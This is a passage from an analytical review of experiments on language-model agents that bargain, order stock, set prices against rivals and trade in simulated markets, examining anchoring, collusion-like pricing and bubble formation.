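The two right-hand columns are perfectly correlated, even though the opening and the price never changed. If costs and values were drawn at random from the ranges in the experiment, a hundred games with this same opening and price would have a rank correlation above 0.9, which is about as high as Gemini's. The example is plausible because many real openings were exactly 50.

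The openings may still have a large effect. When the researchers repeated the games at other temperatures, Claude's correlation rose from 0.71 at temperature 0 to 0.90 at temperature 1. A higher temperature makes the openings more random, which should have weakened the correlation if the openings had not affected the final prices. Claude's deals therefore probably did follow its openings. Gemini's correlation barely changed (0.90 and 0.92), which is weak evidence either way.

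A better experiment would keep both private values the same in every game and have a program set the seller's first offer to 50 or 70 at random before the model takes over. The anchoring index of the opening would then be the difference between the two average final prices divided by 20, the gap between the two offers. Neither the seller's cost nor the rescaling could distort it.

A researcher can separate anchoring from splitting the difference by looking at the buyer's first counteroffer. If the buyer counters with 40 after an opening of 50 and also after an opening of 70, the midpoints are 45 and 55, so the index is 10 / 20 = 0.5 without any anchoring. If the counteroffer instead rises to 46 after the higher opening, the second midpoint is 58 and the index is 0.65. The extra 0.15 comes from the change in the buyer's counteroffer. That change could still be reasonable, because a high opening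 may mean the seller has a high cost. In a further version of the game, the buyer would learn that the opening was drawn at random and therefore carries no information about cost.

### Sellers with instructions to open high

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, came closer to an experiment on the opening offer. They used 161 items from a dataset of online bargaining and gave each side a target price. In one condition, they prompted the seller to open above the target but didn't specify a figure. In another, they also told the buyer about this tactic in its prompt. They ran 322 negotiations in each condition and randomly assigned personalities to both sides.

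The researchers report the results as utilities, which depend on minimum and maximum acceptable prices that they never gave the agents. Converting the average utilities back to prices shows where the average final price fell between the buyer's target (0%) and the seller's target (100%).

| Seller and buyer | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
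| GPT-4o and GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 and Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 55% | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 and QwQ | 50% | 67% | 49% |

The instruction had a large effect on every pair. GPT-4o's buyers paid almost exactly the seller's target price. Warning the buyer removed less than a fifth of the price increase for GPT-4o and about half of it for Qwen2.5.

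Because the researchers assigned the instruction, it must have caused the higher prices, but it may have done so by changing more than the opening offer. In one pair of negotiations over a flat, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. Without the instruction, the GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The opening offer rose by $200 but the price rose by $300, because the seller also conceded less afterwards ($300 instead of $400). This is a single example and may be partly chance. Still, a prompt that explains a hard-bargaining tactic could easily make an agent bargain harder throughout, and the average prices can't be used to separate that effect from the effect of the opening offer.

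The last two rows of the table have reasoning models as buyers. Both o1 and QwQ paid less than the ordinary models in all three conditions. Without a warning, however, the seller's tactic raised o1's price by about 28 percentage points, slightly more than it raised GPT-4o's, and only QwQ resisted better than its ordinary counterpart. These results only partly support Takenami and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. A warning removed about half of o1's price increase and all of QwQ's. Reasoning seems to have helped o1 mainly when the prompt pointed out the tactic.

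The researchers also compared 50 pairs of negotiations in which o1 and GPT-4o faced the same opening offer after a warning, and o1 got the lower price in 35. This isn't good evidence that o1 resists anchoring either, since it also paid less when nobody was using the tactic.

After each negotiation, the agents answered a questionnaire about their satisfaction. In 32 of 50 cases, GPT-4o's buyers reported more satisfaction when the seller had opened high, although they usually paid more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that talking the seller down from a high opening felt like a success. A model's answers to such a questionnaire probably don't reflect feelings, but they show that a business can't rely on its agent to report a bad deal.

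### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent should depend less on the opening offer if it understands what the other side cares about. A car dealer who knows a buyer badly wants a red car, for example, can offer red in return for a higher price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make such trades. The agents bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had private weights that determined how much it gained from each term. Some agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

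The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model whose written reasoning the researchers could read. Agents with the list mostly identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation, but they used this knowledge poorly. Sellers without the list averaged 0.446 on a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is the ideal contract. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average fell to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, apparently because sellers used the list to decide what to concede.

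In the 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about the price. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as anchoring followed by small adjustments.

The permitted range of prices was the same in every negotiation, so the rescaling problem doesn't arise here. But the openings weren't random, and the first proposals may have differed in other ways. If a negotiation begins with a luxury interior and an extended warranty, the first price will probably be high, and so will the final one if the package stays roughly the same. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare openings for identical packages or set the first price themselves.

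The price might also have stayed near its starting point because the agents hardly treated it as something to trade. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, buyers got their way in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred interior or model didn't get a much higher price in return. The difference averaged less than $1,000 on cars that cost tens of thousands. Agents that haggle over the interior and leave the price alone would produce the same strong link between the first price and the last, even if the first price didn't influence their judgment.

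The researchers then required both agents, before each offer, to list what they would give and what they would ask for. This made single offers look more like trades but didn't make the final contracts more efficient. When both sides had the lists, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose from 13% to 20%.

### Who opens, and who can afford to wait

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, controlled which side made the first offer. In their supply-chain game, a buyer and a seller negotiate the size and total price of an order. Each unit costs the seller 30 and retails for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), but the seller knows only that each is equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played, and the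 whole study covers 9,840 negotiations.

Liang and Xu compare the agents with a theoretical standard, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's plan is the best response to the other's and each side uses the rules of probability to update its beliefs from the offers it sees. Negotiators who followed it would agree after 1.25 rounds on average, but the agents took 2.98. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, assuming delay doesn't reduce those gains.

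The game does put a price on delay, through a discount factor for each side that both can see. At 0.9, a gain loses a tenth of its value with every extra round, and at 0.4 it loses 60%. Economic theory predicts that this matters far more than who opens. In Rubinstein's classic model of 1982, where both sides know everything and can go on making offers forever, the side that opens gets

share = (1 − other side's factor) / (1 − product of the two factors)

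The table applies this formula to the four pairs of discount factors in the main experiment.

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share if the buyer opens | Buyer's share if the seller opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 27% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 94% | 84% |

Making the first offer adds 5 to 9 percentage points to the buyer's share, while changes in patience move that share by as much as 78 points. The agents' results fit this general pattern. The discount factors, which represent patience, explained 90% of the variation in the split that Liang and Xu could attribute to the features they varied. The model's capability, the level of demand and who proposed first together accounted for the remaining 10%.

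This result and the human finding that the side that opens does better come from very different settings, so they may not conflict. The agents in the supply-chain game knew the costs, the retail price and each other's patience, so they had less reason to rely on the first offer than a person haggling over something of uncertain value. The 90% also depends on the design, since patience would have explained much less if Liang and Xu had varied it only between 0.85 and 0.9. They also controlled who opened but not how high the opening offer was, so the size of the first offer could still strongly affect the price even if who made it hardly mattered.

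The discount factor is a number in the prompt. A round of messages between agents takes seconds, so the factor needn't reflect what the business would lose by waiting. Liang and Xu point out that a business can therefore choose how patient its agent appears. A buyer's agent given a factor of 0.4 may give away most of the gain even if its owner could easily wait a week.

The price also depended on the model. When a model played itself, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Capability didn't reliably predict which company's model would win. Qwen's best model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the other companies' best models, whereas Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. The opening offer can't fully explain the price, because the words around the offers also had an effect. When the agents could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share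 for GPT-5 mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

Weaker models had a more basic problem: they sometimes accepted contracts that lost them money. In the weakest group, which had one older model from each company, one side did this in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% in the middle group and none among the best models. Liang and Xu note that the ability to reason affected reliability, and in the weakest group only Gemini 2.5 Flash has it. For weaker models, a simple check that the price covers the cost would help more than any advice about opening offers.

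### Markets that served real people

The goods in all these experiments were imaginary, but Project Deal used real ones. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025, and Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings and haggled without human involvement. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

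Anthropic ran the same market four times. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. But the estimates rely on completed deals, and Opus may also have been better at finding the right buyers.

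Some of Opus's advantage may have come from its opening offer. An Opus agent selling a lab-grown ruby asked for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked for $40 for the same ruby and got $35. So when several buyers compete, the final price can exceed the seller's opening offer. But we can't tell from this example whether Haiku got less because it opened low or because it judged the ruby's value poorly and would have sold cheaply from any starting point. A direct test would give Haiku the opening offer that Opus chose and let it negotiate from there.

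Telling an agent to be aggressive made no clear difference to the price. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the remaining effect was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay less either. The instructions were not randomly assigned, and with 69 people the study could have missed a modest effect.

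The employees didn't notice that Haiku had got them worse deals. They rated Haiku's deals 4.06 for fairness and Opus's 4.05, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. By then they had seen the results of all four runs, but Anthropic hadn't told them how the runs differed.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The goal was to get people a book they would enjoy, so the result may not carry over to prices. The agents' main handicap was knowing little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked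 two books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other evidence suggests that instructions can matter a great deal. Liang and Xu cite a competition with 182,812 negotiations in which 286 people wrote the agents' prompts, and prompting strategy appeared to be a central influence on the results. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, warmer agents got better outcomes in MIT's international competition. That fits with the failure of aggressive instructions in Project Deal. People who enter a competition also put more thought into their prompts than the employees in Project Deal put into their ten-minute interviews.

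The kind of instruction probably matters too. Telling an agent to "negotiate hard" leaves it to decide what to ask for, and had no detectable effect on prices in Project Deal. Takenami and colleagues told the seller where to start relative to its target. When the buyer had no warning, this instruction moved the price by a sixth to almost half of the distance between the two sides' targets.

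## When do agents' numbers follow market data?

An agent's price follows market data most closely when the agent is the only seller, sets the price many times and sees its profit each time. Under these conditions, one small reasoning model came within 1% of the best price without knowing how demand worked. When agents had rivals, prices ended anywhere from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending partly on how the prompt presented the history. Agents can also ignore a clearly stated fact. Some older models ordered nearly the same amount of stock whether a unit cost 3 or 9.

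### A task with a known right answer

In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock before knowing the demand, and anything left over is worthless. Suppose a newspaper costs 3 and sells for 12. An extra copy is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling is at least 3/12, or 25%. The best order *q* is therefore the one that demand has a 75% chance of not exceeding:

F(*q*) = (price − cost) / price = (12 − 3) / 12 = 0.75

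where F(*q*) is the probability that demand is *q* or less. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300, the best order is 225. Average demand is 150, so a seller who orders 180 has moved 30 / 75 = 40% of the way from the mean to the best order. If the newspaper costs 9 instead, the ratio is 0.25 and the best order is 75.

People tend to order too little when the margin is high and too much when it is low, a pattern known as the pull to centre. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave an ordering task to three models that are now out of date. After each order, the model learned the demand and its profit. The table compares the models' average orders with those of people in an experiment from 2000. The response to cost is the fall in the average order when the cost rises from 3 to 9, divided by 150, the correct fall.

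| | Order at cost 3 (best: 225) | Order at cost 9 (best: 75) | Response to cost | Response with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 5% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 5% | 100% |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −7% | 1% |
| People | 177 | 134 | 29% | not tested |

GPT-4 appears to have moved 43% of the way from mean demand to the best order when the cost was 3, but it ordered almost as much when the cost was 9. Across six versions of the task, with three shapes of demand, its average orders all fell between 163 and 183, while the best orders ranged from 75 to 225. It was probably luck when GPT-4 came close to the best order, as in one version where it ordered 168 and the best order was 165.

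Liu and colleagues attribute the errors largely to anchoring on the mean. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because a pull towards the mean of 150 can't raise an order from the correct 75 all the way to 175. The models often justified their orders by citing the need to balance leftover stock against lost sales, and some calculated the right quantity and then changed it.

The researchers also report that GPT-4's excess order at a cost of 9 was 70% larger than people's. But the human average in that comparison matches the score the researchers give for people who started with the cost of 3. The score for people who started with the cost of 9 implies an order of about 170, close to GPT-4's 172 in that sequence.

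The last column of the table comes from a version in which the prompt gave the formula and demand ranged from 901 to 1,200. In this version, GPT-4o's errors almost vanished and GPT-4's became small. Only LLaMA-8B, which made arithmetic mistakes, still failed to respond to the cost. These results fit poorly with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the biases survive even when a model has the formula, and so must come from its architecture.

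The models had the relevant data but mostly didn't turn it into an order until the prompt included instructions for doing so. GPT-3.5's inflation estimates, by contrast, rose as soon as the prompt included recent inflation rates. Those rates were in the same form as the answer, whereas a unit cost affects the best order only through a formula. Costs may therefore need more explanation in a prompt than competitors' prices do.

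*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between models in a similar task with a high margin. GPT-4o stayed at or near the mean, GPT-4.1 moved about 60% of the way from the mean to the best order, and DeepSeek-V3 moved away from the best order. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no pull towards the mean. A prompt that encouraged slower, more reflective thinking raised Qwen2.5-72B's movement towards the best order from about 30% to 75%.

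Liu and colleagues found that language models chase demand more than people do, while Zhao and colleagues found that they chase it less. Chasing demand means moving the next order towards the latest demand, even though that demand doesn't help predict the next. The two studies measured this differently. Liu and colleagues counted how often an order moved towards the previous demand, which would happen two thirds of the time even if orders and demand were independent random draws from the same range. People often repeated their previous order, which kept their count low. Zhao and colleagues used the correlation between each order and the previous demand, which would be zero for random orders.

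### What changes when there is a rival?

A pricing agent usually can't apply a formula, because it doesn't know how buyers respond to price. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, could learn the best price for a lone seller from its own results. The model tried different prices and settled within 1% of the best one.

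With two sellers, the results no longer identify a single best price. Suppose both sell the same product, which costs them 0.10 per unit, and 1,000 customers buy from whoever is cheaper, if the price is at most 0.36. If both charge 0.36, they split the customers equally and earn 130 each. If one cuts its price to 0.347, it gets all the customers and earns 247. But if the two keep undercutting each other, the price falls almost to cost.

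Economists compare such markets with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither seller can earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price gives the sellers the highest combined profit, which here means charging 0.36. A price index places the actual price between them:

price index = (price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

An index of 0 means the competitive price and 1 means the monopoly price. In a market where products differ slightly, the cheaper seller doesn't get every customer. In the standard version of that market, a unit costs the seller $1, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92, so a price of $1.70 has an index of about 0.5.

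Whether a seller should undercut depends on how much it values future profit. Suppose that in the market with identical products, one price cut would lead both sellers to charge 0.126 from then on, earning 13 each per period. By the rule that Keppo and colleagues use, holding the high price is worthwhile if the seller values a unit of profit next period at no less than this fraction of a unit now:

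(247 − 130) / (247 − 13) = 0.5

If the rival would notice only half of all price cuts, the fraction rises to 0.67. So two sellers with the same sales record can have good reasons to charge very different prices.

Keppo and colleagues put this value, the discount factor, in the prompt. In their market with slightly different products, two agents with a factor of 0 settled at an average price of $1.47, the competitive level. Raising both agents' factor to 0.95 raised the average to $1.80, most of the way to the monopoly price.

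Keppo and colleagues report that wording without numbers also affects prices: the phrases that Fish and colleagues varied in their prompts changed how high prices went, though prices stayed above the competitive level.

### The same history in a different form

*How language model agents reshape price competition* shows that the layout of the price history can matter as much as the instructions. Two agents running Gemini 3 Flash competed for 300 periods in the market where a unit costs $1. In the standard set-up, each agent saw a list of its own price, the rival's price, its sales and its profit in each of the last 100 periods. The researchers then replaced the list with a summary that had one row for each price the agent had tried, showing the average sales and profit at that price. They also tested hiding the rival's prices.

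| History | Rival's prices | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period by period | Visible | $1.91 | 0.97 |
| Summary by price | Visible | $1.71 | 0.53 |
| Period by period | Hidden | $1.73 | 0.56 |
| Summary by price | Hidden | $1.61 | 0.31 |

Each row averages only five runs. The summary lowered the price in every run, but results ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93 across the runs with hidden rival prices, so the effect of hiding them is less certain. Shortening the list to five periods didn't lower prices, so the amount of history can't explain the effect of the summary.

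From a list of periods, an agent can easily see that a rival cut its price after the agent did, which is a reason to keep the price high, while a summary by price makes it easy to see which price earned the most. The agents' notes fit this explanation. Agents that had the list and could see their rivals mentioned something about the rival, such as avoiding a price war, in 96–99% of their notes, compared with 3–6% when they had only a summary and couldn't see the rival's prices. The notes changed along with the prices, though they don't prove how a model chose its price.

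The contrast was even sharper in the market with identical products. Agents with the full list kept 85% of the possible gains for the sellers. Two other set-ups, which used summaries, hid the rival's prices and updated the agents' plans every 25 or 50 periods, left 95% of the gains to the buyers. One of them used the same profit-stressing instructions as the high-price agents, so those instructions alone weren't enough to keep prices high.

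Agents with summaries could also learn quickly. Over 2,000 periods against four standard learning algorithms, an agent that updated every 25 periods earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mostly by charging a little less. The algorithms were still experimenting at that point. Such algorithms typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle when they played each other.

More information about others can make a market work better. In a supply-chain game, Zhao and colleagues measured the ratio of order variation at one stage to that at the next stage closer to the customer. For Qwen2.5-72B, this ratio fell from 13.8 to 4.5 in one comparison and from 23.1 to 10.7 in another when agents could see information about their partners. Unlike rival sellers, who can use each other's prices to avoid competing, supply-chain partners want to meet the same demand.

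### Different rivals and more of them

Businesses won't all configure their agents in the same way. When Keppo and colleagues paired an agent that valued future profit with one that didn't, the price fell from $1.80 to $1.62. When two agents valued future profit but only one could see the other's past prices, the price fell to $1.58. An agent facing a conventional learning algorithm ended at a price of $1.51 or $1.58, depending on whether the algorithm kept learning. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

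Keppo and colleagues also report that prices fell close to the competitive level as the number of agents grew to five. They found this partly because they compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price in their demand formula falls as sellers join. The table shows the benchmarks for each number of sellers, calculated with that formula.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Price index |
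|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 0.42 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 0.26 |

Three agents reached the full monopoly price. Five agents ended about 15% above the competitive price, not 3% as the researchers report. The $1.51 is an average of the lowest price in each run. Having more than three rivals still helped buyers, but less than the original figures suggest.

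### Can agents discover a price by trading?

In the markets above, sellers post prices and a formula determines how much they sell. In a double auction, which most stock exchanges use, buyers and sellers both make offers, and a trade happens when one side accepts the other's price. Each trader knows only their own limit. In a 1962 experiment, the economist Vernon Smith found that people in such a market still converge on the price at which supply equals demand.

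*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with 11 buyers and 11 sellers whose limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25. Supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades per round. The agents could see every earlier offer and trade. The table shows the fifth and last round, averaged over ten runs for each model. Spread is the typical distance of trade prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

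| Traders | Trades | Average price | Spread | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

People's spread was 11.8% in their first round. GPT-5.4 mini took five rounds to get as close to $2.00 as people were in that round, and Gemini's spread had not shrunk by the end.

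The two larger models seem to have failed for different reasons. GPT-5.4 agents usually improved the best offer by one cent and waited for the gap between buyers and sellers to close. Closing a $1 gap takes 100 such steps, and the 22 traders shared only 300 turns per round, so many good trades never happened. A longer round might have helped. Gemini agents accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents, which probably explains why their prices were scattered.

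Struski and colleagues also found that after one side had made the first offer, GPT-5.4 agents on the other side almost always opened at their own limit, giving up all their profit. They describe this as anchoring, but a seller with a limit of $1.25 who opens at $1.25 isn't necessarily moving towards the first offer. That offer may have changed the agents' strategy without acting as an anchor. Varying its size would show whether the replies follow it.

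These results also make the pricing experiments harder to interpret. If agents can miss the competitive price simply because they trade badly, a high price is weak evidence that they are avoiding competition. This objection applies less to Keppo and colleagues' study, because their agents did reach the competitive price when prompted to ignore the future.

### When forecasts create the data

Following market data can also lead agents away from what an asset is worth. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, recreated a laboratory market in which six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so its fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. The forecasts determine the price:

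price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts a price of 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so the forecast looks nearly right. Participants earn money for accurate forecasts. They know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula that turns forecasts into prices.

When people played, the price rose above 300 for at least three periods in a row in five of six markets. The 15 models varied widely. In markets where all six agents used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 throughout and GPT-5 Mini stayed close to 60. The models o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in every run. Qwen3-14B did so only with reasoning on, apparently because it then extrapolated price rises more aggressively.

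The researchers then put six different models into one market. Only two of them formed bubbles on their own, but bubbles appeared in 26 of 50 runs. Some began after a long period of stable prices.

To see how a capable model adapts, Saxena and colleagues placed one with five Qwen3-14B agents. Both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini started with a forecast of 60 and then switched to following the trend. Switching was sensible because if five agents forecast 600 and one forecasts 60, the price is about 489 and the one that forecast 60 earns nothing. Gemini switched faster, partly by predicting what the others would forecast, and earned an average of 536 per period, compared with GPT-5 Mini's 320. Gemini's presence also made the bubbles sharper.

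The models correctly calculated the asset's value, then stopped using that value because the data showed that the others were ignoring it. An agent that sets prices could face the same situation if its competitors' prices come from agents that watch its prices.

### Is a posted budget data or an anchor?

On many freelance sites, a client posts a budget and freelancers bid for the job. Suppose a client posts a budget of $60 an hour, and the agent for the graphic designer from earlier sections would otherwise bid $46. The budget is evidence of what the client can pay but not of what other freelancers will bid. An agent that treats the budget as data should raise its bid if it has no competition, but hardly change it if twenty similar designers are bidding. An agent that anchors on the budget would move its bid towards $60 in both cases.

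In the pricing experiments with identical products, the prompt gave agents the highest price they could usefully charge, which works like a posted budget. Agents with a full price history often ended near that figure. Agents that were given summaries and couldn't see rivals' prices ended near cost, although their prompts also included the figure. The figure alone therefore didn't determine the agents' prices.

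In that market the highest price was also the monopoly price, so an agent could have reached it either by anchoring or by seeking profit. The market with slightly different products separates these two explanations. In some versions, the agents chose from a list of prices that ended at $2.00, but the most profitable prices for the two sellers together were $1.91 and $1.94. The agents' prices averaged $1.94 to $1.95, so they seem to have been seeking profit rather than anchoring on the largest number on the list.

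None of this tests bids for real jobs. An experiment could vary the budget and the number of competing bidders separately, and tell some agents that the site had filled in the budget by default. If a default budget changed the bids as much as one the client had chosen, the agents would be anchoring on the number.

### Starting values that persist

The starting conditions that a designer chooses for a simulated market can affect the results long afterwards. In the newsvendor experiment, GPT-4o's average order at a cost of 9 was about 158 when it started with that cost and 178 when it had faced the lower cost first. The best order was 75 in both cases. In the asset market, the instructions gave 0 to 100 as the likely range for the first prices, which includes the true value of 60. A suggested range of 500 to 600 might have started far more bubbles.

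Feedback should gradually correct a bad start, but an agent's reliance on its own past prices slows this down. *How language model agents reshape price competition* used a simple rule to imitate the agent that updated its plan every 25 periods. The best-fitting version put 55–60% of the weight on the agent's own recent prices and the rest on a search that favoured prices with good recent profits. If each update kept about 58% of the previous plan, roughly 7% of the original plan would be left after five updates, or 125 periods. A starting value could therefore easily distort a short simulation, though its effect would fade in a long one.

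It may not fade at all if the agent stops experimenting. In the standard set-up with the full price history, agents repeated their previous price in 92% of their last 50 decisions. An agent that always charges $1.91 learns nothing more about how much it would sell at $1.60. In a set-up that combined summaries, hidden rival prices and plans spanning 50 periods, agents almost never repeated an action exactly.

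Learning can be hard to tell from persistence. In one run from Keppo and colleagues' study, one agent opened at $5.00 and the other at $1.80. After about 75 periods of trying different prices, both settled at roughly $1.79 or $1.80. The agents may have learned that this price was profitable, or the first may have moved to the price where the second began. The price is also suspiciously round. Across ten runs, the average was again $1.80, with a standard deviation of under three cents.

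Rescaling the currency, as *EconEvals* does, would help distinguish these explanations. If every amount were multiplied by 1.37, an agent that follows its profits should settle near $2.47, while one that favours round numbers might stop at $2.50. A business can't rescale its real market, but it can make its agent try a price well away from the current one every few weeks. This costs some profit, but without it the agent may never collect the data needed to see that its first price was wrong.
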